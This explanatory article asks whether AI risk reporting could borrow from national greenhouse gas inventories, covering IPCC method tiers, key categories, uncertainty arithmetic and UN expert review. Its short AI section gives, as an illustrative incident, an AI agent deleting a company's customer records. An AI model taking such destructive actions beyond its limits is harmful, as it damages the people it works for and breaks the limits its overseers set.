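# Could Climate-Style Tiered Reporting Work for AI Risk?

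## What are greenhouse gas inventories and AI risk reports for?

A greenhouse gas inventory is a country's yearly account of the gases it emits and removes, source by source. Nearly every country has agreed to compile one under shared rules and send it to an international secretariat, which publishes it. Specialists from other countries then review it. Governments have developed this practice since 1992. Reports on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) are much newer and follow no common method. Whether countries could report AI risk the way they report emissions depends largely on what the reports are for, since a report that helps a minister choose a policy may do little to reassure a rival government.

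### What a national inventory contains

A greenhouse gas inventory covers the gases that human activity adds to or removes from the atmosphere. *Introduction to National GHG Inventories* (Goodwin, Gillenwater et al., 2019) sets out the conventions that make countries' totals comparable. Each inventory covers one calendar year and includes the country's territory and the offshore areas under its jurisdiction. Compilers group sub-categories such as cars into categories such as transport, and group those into sectors: energy, industry, agriculture and land use, waste, and a small remainder. They add up the emissions and removals of each gas to get the national total. The inventory consists of standard tables and a written report on the data and methods used.

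Some of these conventions are pragmatic, giving up a little realism for figures that every country can produce. Emissions from petrol count towards the country where it was sold, even if the car was driven elsewhere, because fuel sales are usually much better documented than journeys. Countries report emissions from international shipping and aviation fuel separately from their national totals. They count all emissions and removals on farms and in managed forests as human in origin, on the assumption that natural variation averages out over the years.

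Each government names one body with overall responsibility for its greenhouse gas inventory. Much of the data comes from other organisations, including energy, transport and agriculture ministries, the statistics office, universities and private firms. Goodwin and colleagues advise compilers to use existing national statistics where they can.

According to a leaflet that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) issued with its 2006 guidelines, a good inventory is transparent, complete, consistent over time, comparable between countries and accurate. Accurate means that the estimates are neither too high nor too low, so far as the compilers can judge. Compilers are therefore not supposed to add a safety margin, which might seem strange to people who work on safety.

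### Why states agreed to report

The duty to report dates from the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), which governments adopted in May 1992 and every nation eventually joined, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). Article 12 of the UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention* requires each party (each state that has joined) to send the others a national inventory through the secretariat, "to the extent its capacities permit" and using comparable methods. Developed countries had six months to report after the treaty took effect for them. Most others had three years, or longer if funding came late, and the least developed could choose when to report. If a party marks information as confidential, the secretariat combines it into larger totals before passing it on.

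At that stage, governments used the inventories mainly to learn who was emitting what, because they wanted to limit the amount of greenhouse gas in the atmosphere.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 turned the inventory into a ledger. Its text, in the Centre for International Law's *1997 Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997), committed the industrialised countries to cut their combined emissions to at least 5 per cent below 1990 levels in the years 2008 to 2012. Each received an "assigned amount", the total it could emit over those five years:

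assigned amount = emissions in the base year × the country's agreed percentage × 5

A country that emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and accepted a limit of 92 per cent of that level could emit 460 million tonnes over the five-year period. Overstating its 1990 emissions by 1 per cent would have let it emit another 4.6 million tonnes, unless its later figures contained the same error. Small errors, or a change of method partway through, could now affect whether a country met its limit.

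The protocol therefore had stricter rules. Each industrialised country had to set up a national system for estimating emissions at least a year before the period began and use methods accepted by the IPCC. Teams of foreign experts reviewed the results. If a team and a country could not agree on an estimate, the rules allowed it to be adjusted to the country's disadvantage, so that the country could not gain from doubtful numbers. A country that failed to meet its estimation and reporting duties lost the right to acquire emission credits from projects in other industrialised countries.

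The protocol required no new cuts from developing countries. This exemption, especially for China and India, was the main American objection, and the United States never ratified the protocol.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 dropped the assigned amounts. Each party now writes its own target, a "nationally determined contribution", and the targets differ a good deal in form, so reporting matters more. Article 13 of the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement* establishes the Enhanced Transparency Framework, the common rules for reporting and review, to "build mutual trust and confidence" and promote effective implementation. Every party must provide an inventory and enough information for others to follow progress towards its target. The Center for Climate and Energy Solutions (C2ES), an American non-profit, points out in *National Greenhouse Gas Inventories* (2018) that the same figures are used to track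 both each country's progress and collective progress, which governments review every five years.

Before the Paris Agreement, developed and developing countries reported under different requirements. They now share one set, with "flexibility", meaning lighter requirements, for developing countries that need it. Countries usually report through biennial transparency reports, the first of which were due at the end of 2024. According to the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026), 105 parties had met the mandatory reporting requirements by July 2026, and 14 had not yet filed everything required. The least developed countries and small island states may still file when they choose.

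The largest gap has another cause. The United States, the world's second-largest emitter, left the Paris Agreement on 27 January 2026, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. Its departure from the climate convention takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations notice *United States of America* (2026). It had already failed to report its emissions in 2025. Robbie Andrew, a researcher at the Norwegian institute CICERO, told Carbon Brief that outside groups could still get "pretty close" to the old official figures for carbon dioxide, since American energy data remain detailed. Emissions from agriculture and land use, and emissions of other gases, are far harder to estimate from outside. An official inventory is therefore most useful where nobody else has the data.

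### Who writes the methods and who runs the reporting

The IPCC is an organisation of governments, founded in 1988 and best known for its assessments of climate science. One of its task forces writes the guidelines for inventories. Under the UN climate convention, the parties meet at a regular conference to make decisions, and a secretariat receives the reports, publishes them and organises their review.

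In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the IPCC leaves the parties to choose which gases to report and which "global warming potentials" to use. Compilers use these factors to convert a tonne of methane, say, into its equivalent in carbon dioxide. The IPCC publishes candidate values but does not recommend a set. A country may also replace the IPCC's methods with a better national method, provided it documents that method openly.

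This split keeps scientists out of arguments about what countries owe each other and negotiators out of writing the scientific methods. It also takes time. More than 250 authors worked for two years on the 2006 guidelines, and governments and experts reviewed the drafts twice, sending in over 6,000 comments. The IPCC accepted the result in April 2006. The UNFCCC's *Modalities, procedures and guidelines for the transparency framework for action and support* (2018) made the guidelines compulsory for all Paris parties, for reports due from 2024. Developed countries had switched earlier, but the requirement took effect for all parties eighteen years after the IPCC accepted the guidelines.

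### What a report on AI risk could cover

The natural counterpart of the large emitter is the frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. There are few such companies, and much of what is relevant to the risk is inside them.

Resources are the specialised chips, electricity, data, money and skilled staff used to build and run a model. Computing power is the easiest of these to measure, because engineers can count the calculations used to train a model. That count is roughly comparable to the tonnes of coal recorded in a greenhouse gas inventory. But burning a tonne of coal of a given quality releases a fairly predictable amount of carbon dioxide, and there is no similar rule for estimating harm from the number of calculations.

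Capabilities are what the finished model can do. Developers and outside testers measure them with capability evaluations, which include dangerous tasks such as finding and exploiting a software flaw without help, or guiding a novice through a difficult step in making a pathogen. The results concern what might happen if someone asked the model to do such a task, or if it did so unprompted.

An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or breaks the limits set for it, though the exact definition varies by law. For example, an AI agent might delete a company's customer records. If an engineer blocks the command in time, the event is a near miss, meaning it could have become an incident but did not. Near misses are useful to learn from because they can reveal the same weakness without the damage. But often only insiders know about them, so any count depends heavily on people's willingness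 to report them.

An emissions inventory records gases that have already reached the atmosphere, and the incident section of an AI risk report would also record past events. The report's other subjects, resources and capabilities, matter chiefly because of harm that has not occurred and may never occur. A compiler cannot check a forecast of that harm against past records the way an emissions estimate can be checked against fuel sales.

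### Reports to a government and reports between states

Climate reporting has two layers that are easy to confuse. The operator of a power station may have to report the station's emissions to a national or local authority under domestic law, and Goodwin and colleagues describe how registries of these facility reports can supply data for the national inventory. Each state submits its inventory to all the others under a treaty.

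AI reporting could have either layer or both. When a developer reports to its own government, a regulator can demand documents, hold trade secrets in confidence and punish false statements. Such reporting is meant to let a public authority see a danger inside a company in time to act on it. The European Union and California already impose some duties of this sort.

A government's report to other governments would work differently. It might disclose how much computing power the companies on its territory hold, which dangerous capabilities its tests have found, or how many serious incidents it has logged. The other governments could not compel it to disclose any of this, and its main reason to file would be that they file too. The reasons for secrecy would also differ, since a model that is unusually good at breaking into computer networks is a commercial asset to its developer but may be a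 military asset to the state.

State reports would also depend on developer reports, because a government cannot report information that its companies have not given it. Most states have no frontier developer and might have little to report except incidents, so a few countries would do nearly all of the reporting on resources and capabilities.

### Which parts AI might borrow

Three parts of the climate system look portable, and they serve different purposes.

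The IPCC guidelines for greenhouse gas inventories grade methods into tiers, from simple default factors to detailed models and direct measurement. The IPCC designed them so that countries with small and large budgets could produce comparable estimates. Tiers also help countries improve their estimates, because a country can start with the simple method and move up for the sources that matter most. For AI, equivalent tiers would let a small company, or a government without its own testing laboratory, file a report that readers could still compare with a fuller one.

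Expert review makes countries' figures easier to believe because foreign specialists have examined them. It also helps countries improve their reporting, because reviewers tell them what to fix. According to C2ES's *The Enhanced Transparency Framework*, however, reviewers under the Paris rules may not judge whether a country's target is adequate.

Preparing a report may do some good even before anyone reviews it. The UNFCCC's *Experience and challenges related to implementing Article 13 of the Paris Agreement* (2026) reports that "many" parties, meaning more than twenty, credited the new framework with strengthening their climate governance, for example through better coordination between institutions. These parties were assessing themselves, and many of the developing countries among them had not yet been through review.

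The common framework's shared tables, deadlines and publication again help with comparison, and also with accountability. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) describes reporting as a window into whether nations are keeping their commitments. It gives reporting much of the credit for stronger climate pledges since 2015, and so for a fall in projected warming this century from about 5°C to between 2.6 and 3.1°C. That is a large claim, and UNEP offers no way to separate the effect of the reports from other influences on governments in those years. UNEP also runs programmes that help countries write the reports.

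Accountability here mostly means exposure. Article 13 calls for a "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive" process, and the committee that promotes compliance takes a similar approach. In 2025 it opened 208 cases over missing targets and reports, and followed up with letters, extra time and offers of consultation.

These purposes can conflict. A country has reason to admit gaps in its data if it expects help, but to hide them if it expects criticism. C2ES notes that the sessions in which parties question one another encourage each to present its record in the best possible light. An AI developer would have an even stronger incentive to hide near misses if the office it reported them to could also fine it for them.

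## How do the tiers of method work?

Countries measure very few of their emissions directly. For most sources a compiler multiplies two numbers:

emissions = activity data × emission factor

Activity data measure how much of an emitting activity took place, such as tonnes of coal mined or litres of diesel sold. The emission factor is the amount of gas released per unit of that activity. Many governments already collect activity data for other reasons, such as taxing fuel. Determining an emission factor takes scientific work, and the tiers differ mainly in who has done that work.

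### Defaults, national factors and measurement

With a Tier 1 method, a country takes the emission factor from the IPCC's guidelines and supplies only the activity data. Paustian, Ravindranath and colleagues (2006) point out in the *Introduction* to the IPCC's volume on farming and land use that even the activity data can often come from coarse global datasets, such as crop statistics and land-cover maps.

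A Tier 2 method often keeps the same equation but uses a factor the country has developed for its own conditions. The activity data are usually split into more categories too, such as several kinds of cattle instead of one or two. Tier 3 covers detailed computer models and repeated direct measurement. For farms and forests, the guidelines give no detailed Tier 3 method, only advice on how to check and document whatever method a country develops.

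A country picks a tier for each source, so one inventory can contain all three. Germany uses Tier 3 for aviation. Its compilers count the distance each type of aircraft flew and treat take-off and landing separately from cruising, as *Comparison Between the IPCC Reporting Framework and Country Practice* (Chen and Brauch, 2021) describes. Germany uses Tier 2 for steel. It uses Tier 1 for oil exploration because it has no suitable measurements from individual wells.

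The IPCC also runs a database of alternative emission factors with supporting documentation. A compiler who doubts that a default suits local conditions but cannot afford a study may find a factor there from a country with similar fuels or farms. Compilers have good reason to look because, according to Chen and Brauch, the IPCC calculated its defaults from data collected in the early 1990s in the countries that then belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies.

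### Twenty million tonnes of coal

Coal seams contain methane, which escapes when miners break the coal. According to the IPCC's *Good Practice Guidance and Uncertainty Management in National Greenhouse Gas Inventories*, the amount per tonne depends mostly on the depth of the seam, the method of mining and the coal's rank (how far it has turned from peat towards anthracite). This makes mine methane much harder to estimate than carbon dioxide from burning fuel. Two estimates of US carbon dioxide emissions from fuel in 2018, one based on national energy supply and the other on surveyed consumption, differed by only 1.6 per cent.

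Suppose a country mines 20 million tonnes of coal underground in a year. For seams of middling depth, Boettcher, Garg and colleagues (2019), in *Fugitive Emissions*, give a default of 18 cubic metres of methane per tonne of coal. A cubic metre of methane weighs 0.67 kilograms, so:

20,000,000 tonnes × 18 m³ per tonne × 0.67 kg per m³ = about 241,000 tonnes of methane

Multiplying by 28, the global warming potential of methane under the Paris rules, gives 6.75 million tonnes (Mt) of carbon dioxide equivalent. The result changes a good deal with the factor:

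| Emission factor (m³ per tonne) | When a compiler would use it | Methane (tonnes) | CO₂ equivalent (Mt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Tier 1, average depth under 200 m | 134,000 | 3.8 |
| 18 | Tier 1, 200 to 400 m | 241,000 | 6.75 |
| 25 | Tier 1, over 400 m | 335,000 | 9.4 |
| 12 | Tier 2, invented national factor | 161,000 | 4.5 |

In the last row, the country's scientists have sampled the air from its own mines and arrived at 12 cubic metres per tonne. Reported emissions fall by a third, although the mines release as much as before. Such a change might help a government that is close to missing its target.

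The 12 and the 18 may both be honest estimates. Boettcher and colleagues put the uncertainty of the Tier 1 factor at a factor of two in either direction, so the true figure for the 6.75 Mt estimate could be anywhere from 3.4 to 13.5 Mt. They give ±50 to 75 per cent for Tier 2. These ranges come from expert judgement published in 2000. The default methane factors are older, since the IPCC has carried them over unchanged from its 1996 guidelines.

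Compilers can also get a national emission factor wrong. It should be larger than the amount of gas in the mined coal, because mining also releases gas from the surrounding rock. In a typical longwall mine, where a machine cuts along one long face of coal, the gas comes from up to 150 metres above the seam and 50 metres below it. A compiler who used the gas content of coal samples tested in a laboratory as the emission factor would underreport emissions.

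At Tier 3, mine operators measure the methane in the air leaving the ventilation shafts and add any gas drained through wells, instead of using the formula. For a single longwall operation, the annual figure is probably accurate to within 5 per cent with continuous or daily measurement, 10 per cent with a reading every two weeks and 30 per cent with one every three months. Coal also keeps releasing gas on the conveyor, in stockpiles and on trains. Measuring all of that is not feasible, so even a country with excellent instruments in its mines needs a factor for this part. At the default of 2.5 cubic metres per tonne, this gas would add another 0.9 Mt to the example.

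Sometimes the emissions really do fall. If the mine operators capture 60 million cubic metres of methane, a sixth of the 360 million in the example, and burn it in a flare, the compilers subtract those 40,200 tonnes of methane. They then add back the 2 per cent that the flare leaves unburned and the carbon dioxide from burning the rest. The total falls by about 1 Mt.

That works because the equation for coal has a term for captured gas. Many Tier 1 methods have no such term. *Promoting accuracy in GHG inventories through use of higher-tier methods* (Hanle and Alcobé, 2023) gives the example of a country that repairs leaks across its oil industry. If its inventory compilers keep multiplying oil output by a default factor, the repairs don't change its reported emissions. A government that wants credit for a policy like this needs at least Tier 2 for that source.

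The compilers use a decision tree to choose a tier for their mines. If they have measurements from every mine, they should use Tier 3. If they have measurements only from the gassy mines, they should use Tier 3 for those and Tier 2 for the others. If they have no measurements but do have factors for their own coal basins, they should use Tier 2. If they have neither, the choice depends on how much underground mining contributes to the national total. Tier 1 is enough for a minor source, but for a major one the country should collect measurements.

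### Choosing where to spend the effort

The IPCC calls a source that matters this much a key category. Under *Methodological Choice and Identification of Key Categories* (Goodwin, Paciornik and Gillenwater, 2019), a source can qualify through its size, its trend or its contribution to the inventory's uncertainty. To test for size, compilers divide each source's emissions by the national total, rank the shares from largest to smallest and add them up until the sum passes 95 per cent. The sources they have counted by then are key categories.

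The table below is for an invented country that emits 100 Mt a year, so the running total is also a percentage. The underground coal mines from the example emit 7 Mt of this. The last two columns are for the uncertainty calculation further on.

| Source | Emissions (Mt) | Running total | Uncertainty (±%) | Uncertainty (±Mt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power stations | 40 | 40 | 5 | 2.0 |
| Road vehicles | 22 | 62 | 5 | 1.1 |
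| Cattle | 12 | 74 | 30 | 3.6 |
| Cement | 10 | 84 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Underground coal mines | 7 | 91 | 75 | 5.25 |
| Landfills | 5 | 96 | 60 | 3.0 |
| Fertiliser on fields | 3 | 99 | 100 | 3.0 |
| Railways | 1 | 100 | 5 | 0.05 |

The first six sources bring the cumulative total above 95 per cent. Under the decision trees, the country will generally need Tier 2 or 3 for these six, but it can use Tier 1 for fertiliser and railways. A developing country that needs flexibility may use an 85 per cent threshold instead, which here would remove only landfills from the six.

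The IPCC's *Methodological Choice and Recalculation* bases the 95 per cent line on a study of several inventories, in which the sources above the line accounted for about 90 per cent of the uncertainty. In this invented country they account for 84 per cent, because fertiliser emissions are small but very uncertain.

Countries do not always have to use a higher-tier method for a key category. The general decision tree lets compilers use whatever method their data allow if collecting the data for a higher tier would seriously weaken their work on other key categories, provided they explain why. Under the Paris rules, a country "should make every effort" to use the recommended tier but "shall" document its reasons if it falls back on Tier 1. Reviewers issue a recommendation when a country misses a "shall" but only an encouragement when it misses a "should". Goodwin and colleagues add that the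 estimates for such sources should be improved first.

The analysis is partly circular, because compilers use the estimates to decide which of them to improve. Suppose the invented country had used the low default for its coal mines, 10 cubic metres per tonne, and reported 3.75 Mt from them. The four largest sources would then make up almost 87 per cent of a slightly smaller total. With a threshold of 85 per cent, the mines would no longer be a key category, and the compilers would have less reason to check whether 10 was right. The mines would still qualify at 95 per cent.

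The result also depends heavily on how finely the compilers divide the list of sources. Goodwin and colleagues warn against splitting a large source that uses a single method into many small ones, because none of them might then be large enough to count. They also advise compilers not to rely on the arithmetic alone, and to consider, for instance, sources that they expect to grow fast, suspect of being very uncertain or have not estimated at all. Hanle and Alcobé would add any source that the government has promised to cut.

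### How uncertain is the total?

For each estimate, compilers give a range that they are 95 per cent confident contains the true value. Half the width of that range, as a percentage of the estimate, is the uncertainty, U. The IPCC's *Uncertainties* (2006) contains two approaches to combining uncertainties, and the simpler one, called error propagation, needs only two formulas. The first gives the uncertainty of a product, such as activity data times an emission factor:

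U = √(U_activity² + U_factor²)

Suppose coal output is known to ±5 per cent and the methane factor to ±75 per cent, a rough stand-in for the lopsided Tier 1 range, which runs from half the estimate to double it. The combined uncertainty in the emissions estimate is √(25 + 5,625), or about 75.2 per cent. Perfect coal statistics would reduce it only to 75 per cent, so money for improvements should go towards a better methane factor.

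The second formula gives the uncertainty of a sum, where E is the emissions from each source:

U_total = √[(U₁E₁)² + (U₂E₂)² + …] ÷ (E₁ + E₂ + …)

The last column of the table above lists each source's uncertainty in million tonnes. The squares of those figures add up to about 64.7, and the square root of that sum is 8.0, so the country's total is 100 Mt, give or take 8 per cent. This is a much smaller percentage uncertainty than for cattle or coal mines alone, because the formula assumes that errors in different sources are independent and partly cancel out.

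Changing a few figures in the table shows why uncertainty matters when a country chooses which estimates to improve. Halving the uncertainty for power stations, the country's largest source, would reduce the total uncertainty only from 8.0 to 7.9 per cent. Installing continuous monitoring in coal mines and reducing their uncertainty to ±5 per cent would reduce the total uncertainty to 6.1 per cent, although the mines emit less than a fifth as much as the power stations.

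Compilers with uncertainty figures for each source can therefore run the key category analysis a second way. They multiply each source's share by its uncertainty, rank the results from largest to smallest, and count sources as key until the running total reaches 90 per cent of the sum. In the invented country this again produces six key categories, but coal mines come first, power stations come fifth, and fertiliser replaces cement. The IPCC prefers this method where a country has the data.

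According to the GHG Management Institute, the error propagation formulas assume that the inputs follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and work poorly when inputs are correlated. If two sources depend on the same uncertain factor, their errors will go in the same direction, and the total will be less certain than the formula suggests. The alternative is a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws random values from each input's range many thousands of times and records how much the total varies. Hanle and Alcobé advise countries with small teams to start with the formulas and use the effort they save to improve their estimates.

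### Five principles and a changing method

The IPCC expects an inventory to be transparent, accurate, complete, consistent and comparable. All five qualities become harder to maintain when a country moves up a tier, as the coal example can illustrate for each one.

A transparent report gives enough detail about the new factor of 12 for an outsider to follow how the scientists got it and judge whether the work was sound. For accuracy, compilers must avoid bias and reduce uncertainty as far as is practical. For completeness, the samples must represent the whole country. If the samples come from only one coalfield, the compilers can use the new factor there and keep the old one elsewhere, counting each mine exactly once.

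Emissions totals get harder to compare as countries replace common defaults with their own methods. In a case study of the German steel industry, Chen and Brauch found that different methods allowed by the guidelines gave significantly different emissions estimates for the same activity. They want the IPCC to set out best practice for each category, drawn from what countries already do. That would make totals easier to compare, though countries might lose some freedom to use methods that suit them better. For now, comparability depends mostly on the shared tables, in which countries generally fill in the same cells whatever tier they use. Countries describe their methods in an accompanying document.

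A change of tier most directly threatens the principle of consistency. If the country mined 20 million tonnes every year from 1990 but applied the old factor up to 2023 and the new one from 2024, its mine emissions would appear to drop from 6.75 to 4.5 Mt in a single year. Compilers who change a method therefore have to recalculate the earlier years too, which here gives a flat 4.5 Mt for the whole series.

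Recalculating past emissions requires past data, and old measurements may not exist. The guidelines contain several "splicing" techniques for filling the gaps, including interpolating between known years and using a related statistic as a substitute. For coal, *Fugitive Emissions* (Carras, Franklin and colleagues, 2006) advises compilers who move to Tier 3 to calculate the emission factor implied by the measured years and apply it to coal output in earlier years. If recent measurements imply 12 cubic metres per tonne and the country mined 15 million tonnes in 1995, the revised figure for 1995 is 3.4 Mt, compared with 5.1 Mt using the old default.

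The method assumes that the mines of 1995 were like today's. Carras and colleagues warn that the mix of mines may have changed, that some mines give off gas regardless of how much coal they produce, and that a closed mine's records may disappear along with the company. The further back the series goes, the more it depends on such assumptions. The Paris rules require countries to report every year from 1990, but those using flexibility may report only the base year of their target and every year from 2020.

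Sometimes the IPCC itself changes the method. Compilers used to count methane drained from a coal seam in the year miners reached that coal. The 2006 guidelines assigned it to the year the gas escaped, so countries with drained mines had reason to revise their earlier figures even though they had learned nothing new about the mines.

### When there is no number

A blank cell in a reporting table could mean that the source does not exist in that country, that the compilers lacked data, or that they are withholding the figure. Countries therefore enter a short code, called a notation key. "NO" means that the activity does not occur, as with coal mining in a country without mines.

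"NE" ("not estimated") means that the emissions may exist but the compilers have not calculated them. The UNFCCC's 2018 rules let a country leave out a source as insignificant if it emits less than 0.05 per cent of national emissions or 500,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, whichever is lower. All the sources left out in this way must together stay under 0.1 per cent of national emissions. In the invented country, the limit for a single source would be 50,000 tonnes. Countries using flexibility get limits twice as high. An "NE" for a large source is an admitted gap, which reviewers can ask about.

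"C" means "confidential". If a country has a single aluminium smelter, publishing the smelter's output would reveal business information to the company's competitors. The compilers can enter "C" for the smelter and include its emissions in a larger total. The national total stays complete and readers can still see that the source exists, but they can't check the calculation.

Confidentiality can also affect the method, because some mine operators treat their gas drainage data as secret. In such cases, Boettcher and colleagues suggest that compilers estimate how much gas the drainage system collects and subtract the reductions they know about. The result is less exact than the operator's own figures.

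### One system for rich and poor countries

Tier 1 lets nearly every country take part because it supplies default values for much of what a country hasn't measured. A country can estimate its cattle emissions, for example, without measuring methane from its own cattle. The total will be less certain than one made with higher tiers, but it uses the same categories and units and usually shows which sources are largest. A country's first full set of Tier 1 estimates also gives it the data it needs for its first key category analysis.

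Defaults cover only half of the formula, however. A country still needs to know how many cattle it has or how much fuel it burned, and many poor countries lack those figures. In a survey reported by Hanle and Alcobé, 43 per cent of the least developed countries and small island states called the national inventory the hardest part of their climate reporting. A 2021 study by the International Institute for Environment and Development (IIED) of 109 reports by the least developed countries found that some countries had statistics in the wrong form, such as the money earned from a product instead of the quantity sold. Others had hired outside consultants for one report at a time, so they had no lasting team or archive when the next one was due.

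Moving up a tier mostly takes staff time, fieldwork and cooperation between institutions. Hanle and Alcobé collected accounts from three countries that had done it.

South Africa wanted its own carbon dioxide emission factors for petrol, diesel and other liquid fuels. In 2021, with support from the German development agency GIZ and the World Resources Institute, a contractor collected fuel samples from major filling stations in different provinces in summer and winter. The team could not afford as many samples as it wanted. It also lacked the equipment to measure the carbon in gases, so it had to calculate the factor for liquefied petroleum gas. The team published the results in a journal, and the factors are now in the IPCC's database, where other countries with similar fuels can use them. South Africa is applying them to every year from 2000 so that the change does not create a false trend.

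Colombia moved to Tier 2 for cattle mainly to qualify for programmes that pay for reductions in livestock methane. Its old method had two groups of cattle, dairy cows and all the rest. The new one divides cattle into seven groups in each of ten regions. Seven regions had no high-yielding dairy cows, which left 63 combinations of group and region, each with one factor for the methane that cattle belch and another for their manure. The team also had to adapt the IPCC's equations, which were designed for European breeds, because over 80 per cent of Colombia's herd is of the Indian type. Colombia already had a livestock census and a national database of pasture quality, without which few countries could have done this.

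Chile took longer. For its first two inventories, published in 2001 and 2011, it assumed that the area of regrowing forest never changed and used expert judgement for how fast the trees grew. As a result, the reported amount of carbon absorbed by the forest was the same every year. The country's forest institute already ran a national survey of trees that could replace much of the guesswork, but it left out remote southern islands with millions of hectares of forest. A project funded by the Global Environment Facility extended the survey to them between 2015 and 2018. The 2020 inventory was the first to use survey data for all the forest it covered. Chile's compilers say their main difficulty was persuading the institutions that held the data that the inventory mattered.

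Some countries lack the money to develop national factors. Ethiopia has identified cement as a key category and begun work on one for it, but it is still looking for funds to collect data and test samples at its plants. Hanle and Alcobé tell such countries not to worry about a perfect inventory. After 25 years of reporting, some developed countries still use Tier 1 for some of their key categories.

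## How are inventories reviewed, and what has review achieved?

When a government files a biennial transparency report, the climate secretariat in Bonn organises a review by experts from other countries. They check the greenhouse gas inventory against the reporting rules and assess the country's progress towards its target. For a developed country, they also look at what it reported about money and help for poorer ones. According to Icmeli (2026) in *Transparency Outlook*, reviewers also suggest improvements and identify where the country needs help to make them.

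### A review from start to finish

Governments nominate experts to a roster, and the experts take exams in the subjects they want to review. The secretariat picks each country's review team, which covers all the sectors and includes nobody from that country. Two lead reviewers run the team, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. According to UN Climate Change's *Technical Reviews Advance Climate Transparency and Reporting Capacity* (2025), 225 experts worked on the 29 reviews of the first half of 2025, or about eight per review. Most also have regular jobs, often in the ministries and institutes that write their own countries' reports.

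The rules allow four formats. For an in-country review, the team spends a week with the people who compiled the report. For a centralized review, the experts gather in one place, usually Bonn, and question the officials remotely. In a desk review, the experts work from their own offices. In a simplified review, secretariat staff, rather than an expert team, run standard checks on the inventories that developed countries file in the years between full reports.

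Visits are the most thorough format, and the rules call for one after a country's first report, but a developing country that needs flexibility may choose a centralized review instead. A UNFCCC list of every review up to 19 May 2026 contains 65 visits, 17 centralized reviews and no desk reviews. Brazil, Indonesia and China had centralized reviews. The review of China, the world's largest emitter, took place in Bonn during one week of September 2025.

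For the country that replaced the default methane factor for its coal mines with a lower one of its own, the experts would see before the review week that emissions per tonne of coal had dropped out of the usual range. They would ask in writing how many mines the scientists sampled, in which coalfields, and whether they counted the gas from the surrounding rock. The compilers might answer with a study that settles the matter. If the study covered only one of three coalfields, the team would draft a recommendation that the country either limit the new factor to that coalfield or show that the sampled mines are typical.

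The team discusses its draft findings with the officials during the week. The country can comment on the draft afterwards, but the team decides the final text, which the secretariat publishes. The reviewers work from documents, spreadsheets and officials' answers. They take no measurements, so a wrong number can pass review if it is well documented. Atmospheric measurements have sometimes revealed such errors.

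The review also lists what the country lacks, which the rules call capacity-building needs. A recommendation identifies a departure from the reporting rules, such as a missing source, and the need behind it might be that nobody in the ministry knows how to estimate that source. Common needs in the first reviews, which covered countries as different as Andorra, South Africa and Türkiye, included better data collection systems and firmer arrangements between institutions, according to UNFCCC's *BTR Review Newsletter* (2025). Teams have drawn up these lists inconsistently. At the yearly meeting of lead reviewers in Bonn in May 2026, 87 experts told teams to merge related needs into a short list ranked by how much each would improve the next report. The guidance is in UNFCCC's *Conclusions from the 3rd meeting of lead reviewers of biennial transparency reports* (2026).

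A country is largely responsible for following up on its own review. It should describe in its next report what it did about each recommendation, and the next review team checks this.

A public stage called "facilitative, multilateral consideration of progress" follows the review. Other governments send written questions, and then the country presents its report at a UN meeting and takes more questions. Every party must take part, including those that file nothing. If a report is more than twelve months late, the secretariat arranges for the country to appear anyway.

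### When reviewers could change the numbers

Kyoto's reviewers had more power because each tonne counted towards a legal limit. If a team found an estimate missing or inconsistent with the IPCC's guidance, it first asked the country for a better one. If none came, the team could calculate its own figure and adjust it by a margin against the country's interest. This adjustment raised emissions for a year in which the limit applied and lowered them for the base year, which determined the size of the limit. With a hypothetical margin of a fifth, mine emissions of 6.75 Mt would become 8.1 Mt in a limit year and 5.4 Mt in the base year.

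Teams seldom had to make such an adjustment, since a country could avoid it by sending a sound estimate in time.

Disputes that a review team and a country could not settle went to a compliance committee, whose enforcement branch could suspend a country from Kyoto's carbon markets. Greece was the first country suspended, in April 2008. It had moved its inventory work to another institution, and reviewers doubted that the new arrangement could keep producing a sound inventory. Greece rebuilt its system, and the branch lifted the suspension that November after another review.

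Bulgaria lost access to emissions trading in 2010, and Romania, Ukraine and Lithuania lost it in 2011. All four emitted far less than their limits allowed, because much of their heavy industry had collapsed after 1990. They could sell the difference to other countries, so losing access over a poor inventory could cost them money. Each regained access within about a year by repairing its inventory or the institutions behind it.

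This is good evidence that penalties can improve reporting, but it comes from countries that wanted to use the market. Kyoto's penalty for exceeding the emissions limit was harsher, requiring a country to make up 1.3 tonnes in the next period for every excess tonne. Canada, whose emissions were well above its limit, announced in December 2011 that it was leaving the protocol.

### Review without penalties

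The negotiators of the Paris Agreement gave up these powers as part of a bargain. The United States wanted each country to set its own target, while the European Union wanted binding targets. Many developing countries wanted binding targets for rich countries and voluntary ones for themselves. New Zealand suggested a hybrid, in which all countries would set their own targets but report on them under common, compulsory rules. South Africa warned that transparency could not replace legal force, but the negotiators settled on the hybrid.

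The Paris Agreement made review stricter for developing countries, which had previously gone through a lighter "technical analysis" that did not consider whether they met their targets. For developed countries, review became milder in some respects. Governments had first promised a "non-intrusive, non-punitive" process only to developing countries, and the agreement extended that promise to all countries.

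Under the Paris rules, a review team cannot replace a country's figure with its own. It also may not judge the country's target, whether its domestic policies are adequate, or whether it really needs flexibility. A developing country decides for itself whether to use a flexibility provision, for example by reporting three gases instead of seven. It has to name the provision, explain what prevents it from meeting the full requirement and estimate when it will be able to. Reviewers can point out that an explanation is missing, but they can't argue that the government has enough statisticians to do better or that its deadline is too generous.

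Flexibility seems to help some governments that have few specialists, though it doesn't always work smoothly. One party told the UNFCCC that it needed clear guidance and technical support before the flexibility provisions would make reporting easier. Another wanted a manual so that all review teams would treat flexibility the same way. A third plans to use its review to rely less on flexibility in later reports.

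In May 2026, the lead reviewers also decided how to treat conditional targets. A country might promise to cut emissions by 10 per cent on its own and by 30 per cent if it receives enough foreign finance. The country itself reports whether the finance came. If it reports that only part of the money arrived, the review team leaves the 30 per cent target out of its assessment, unless the country asks to have it considered. This respects the terms of the country's offer, but it also means that nobody in the review checks whether the condition really failed.

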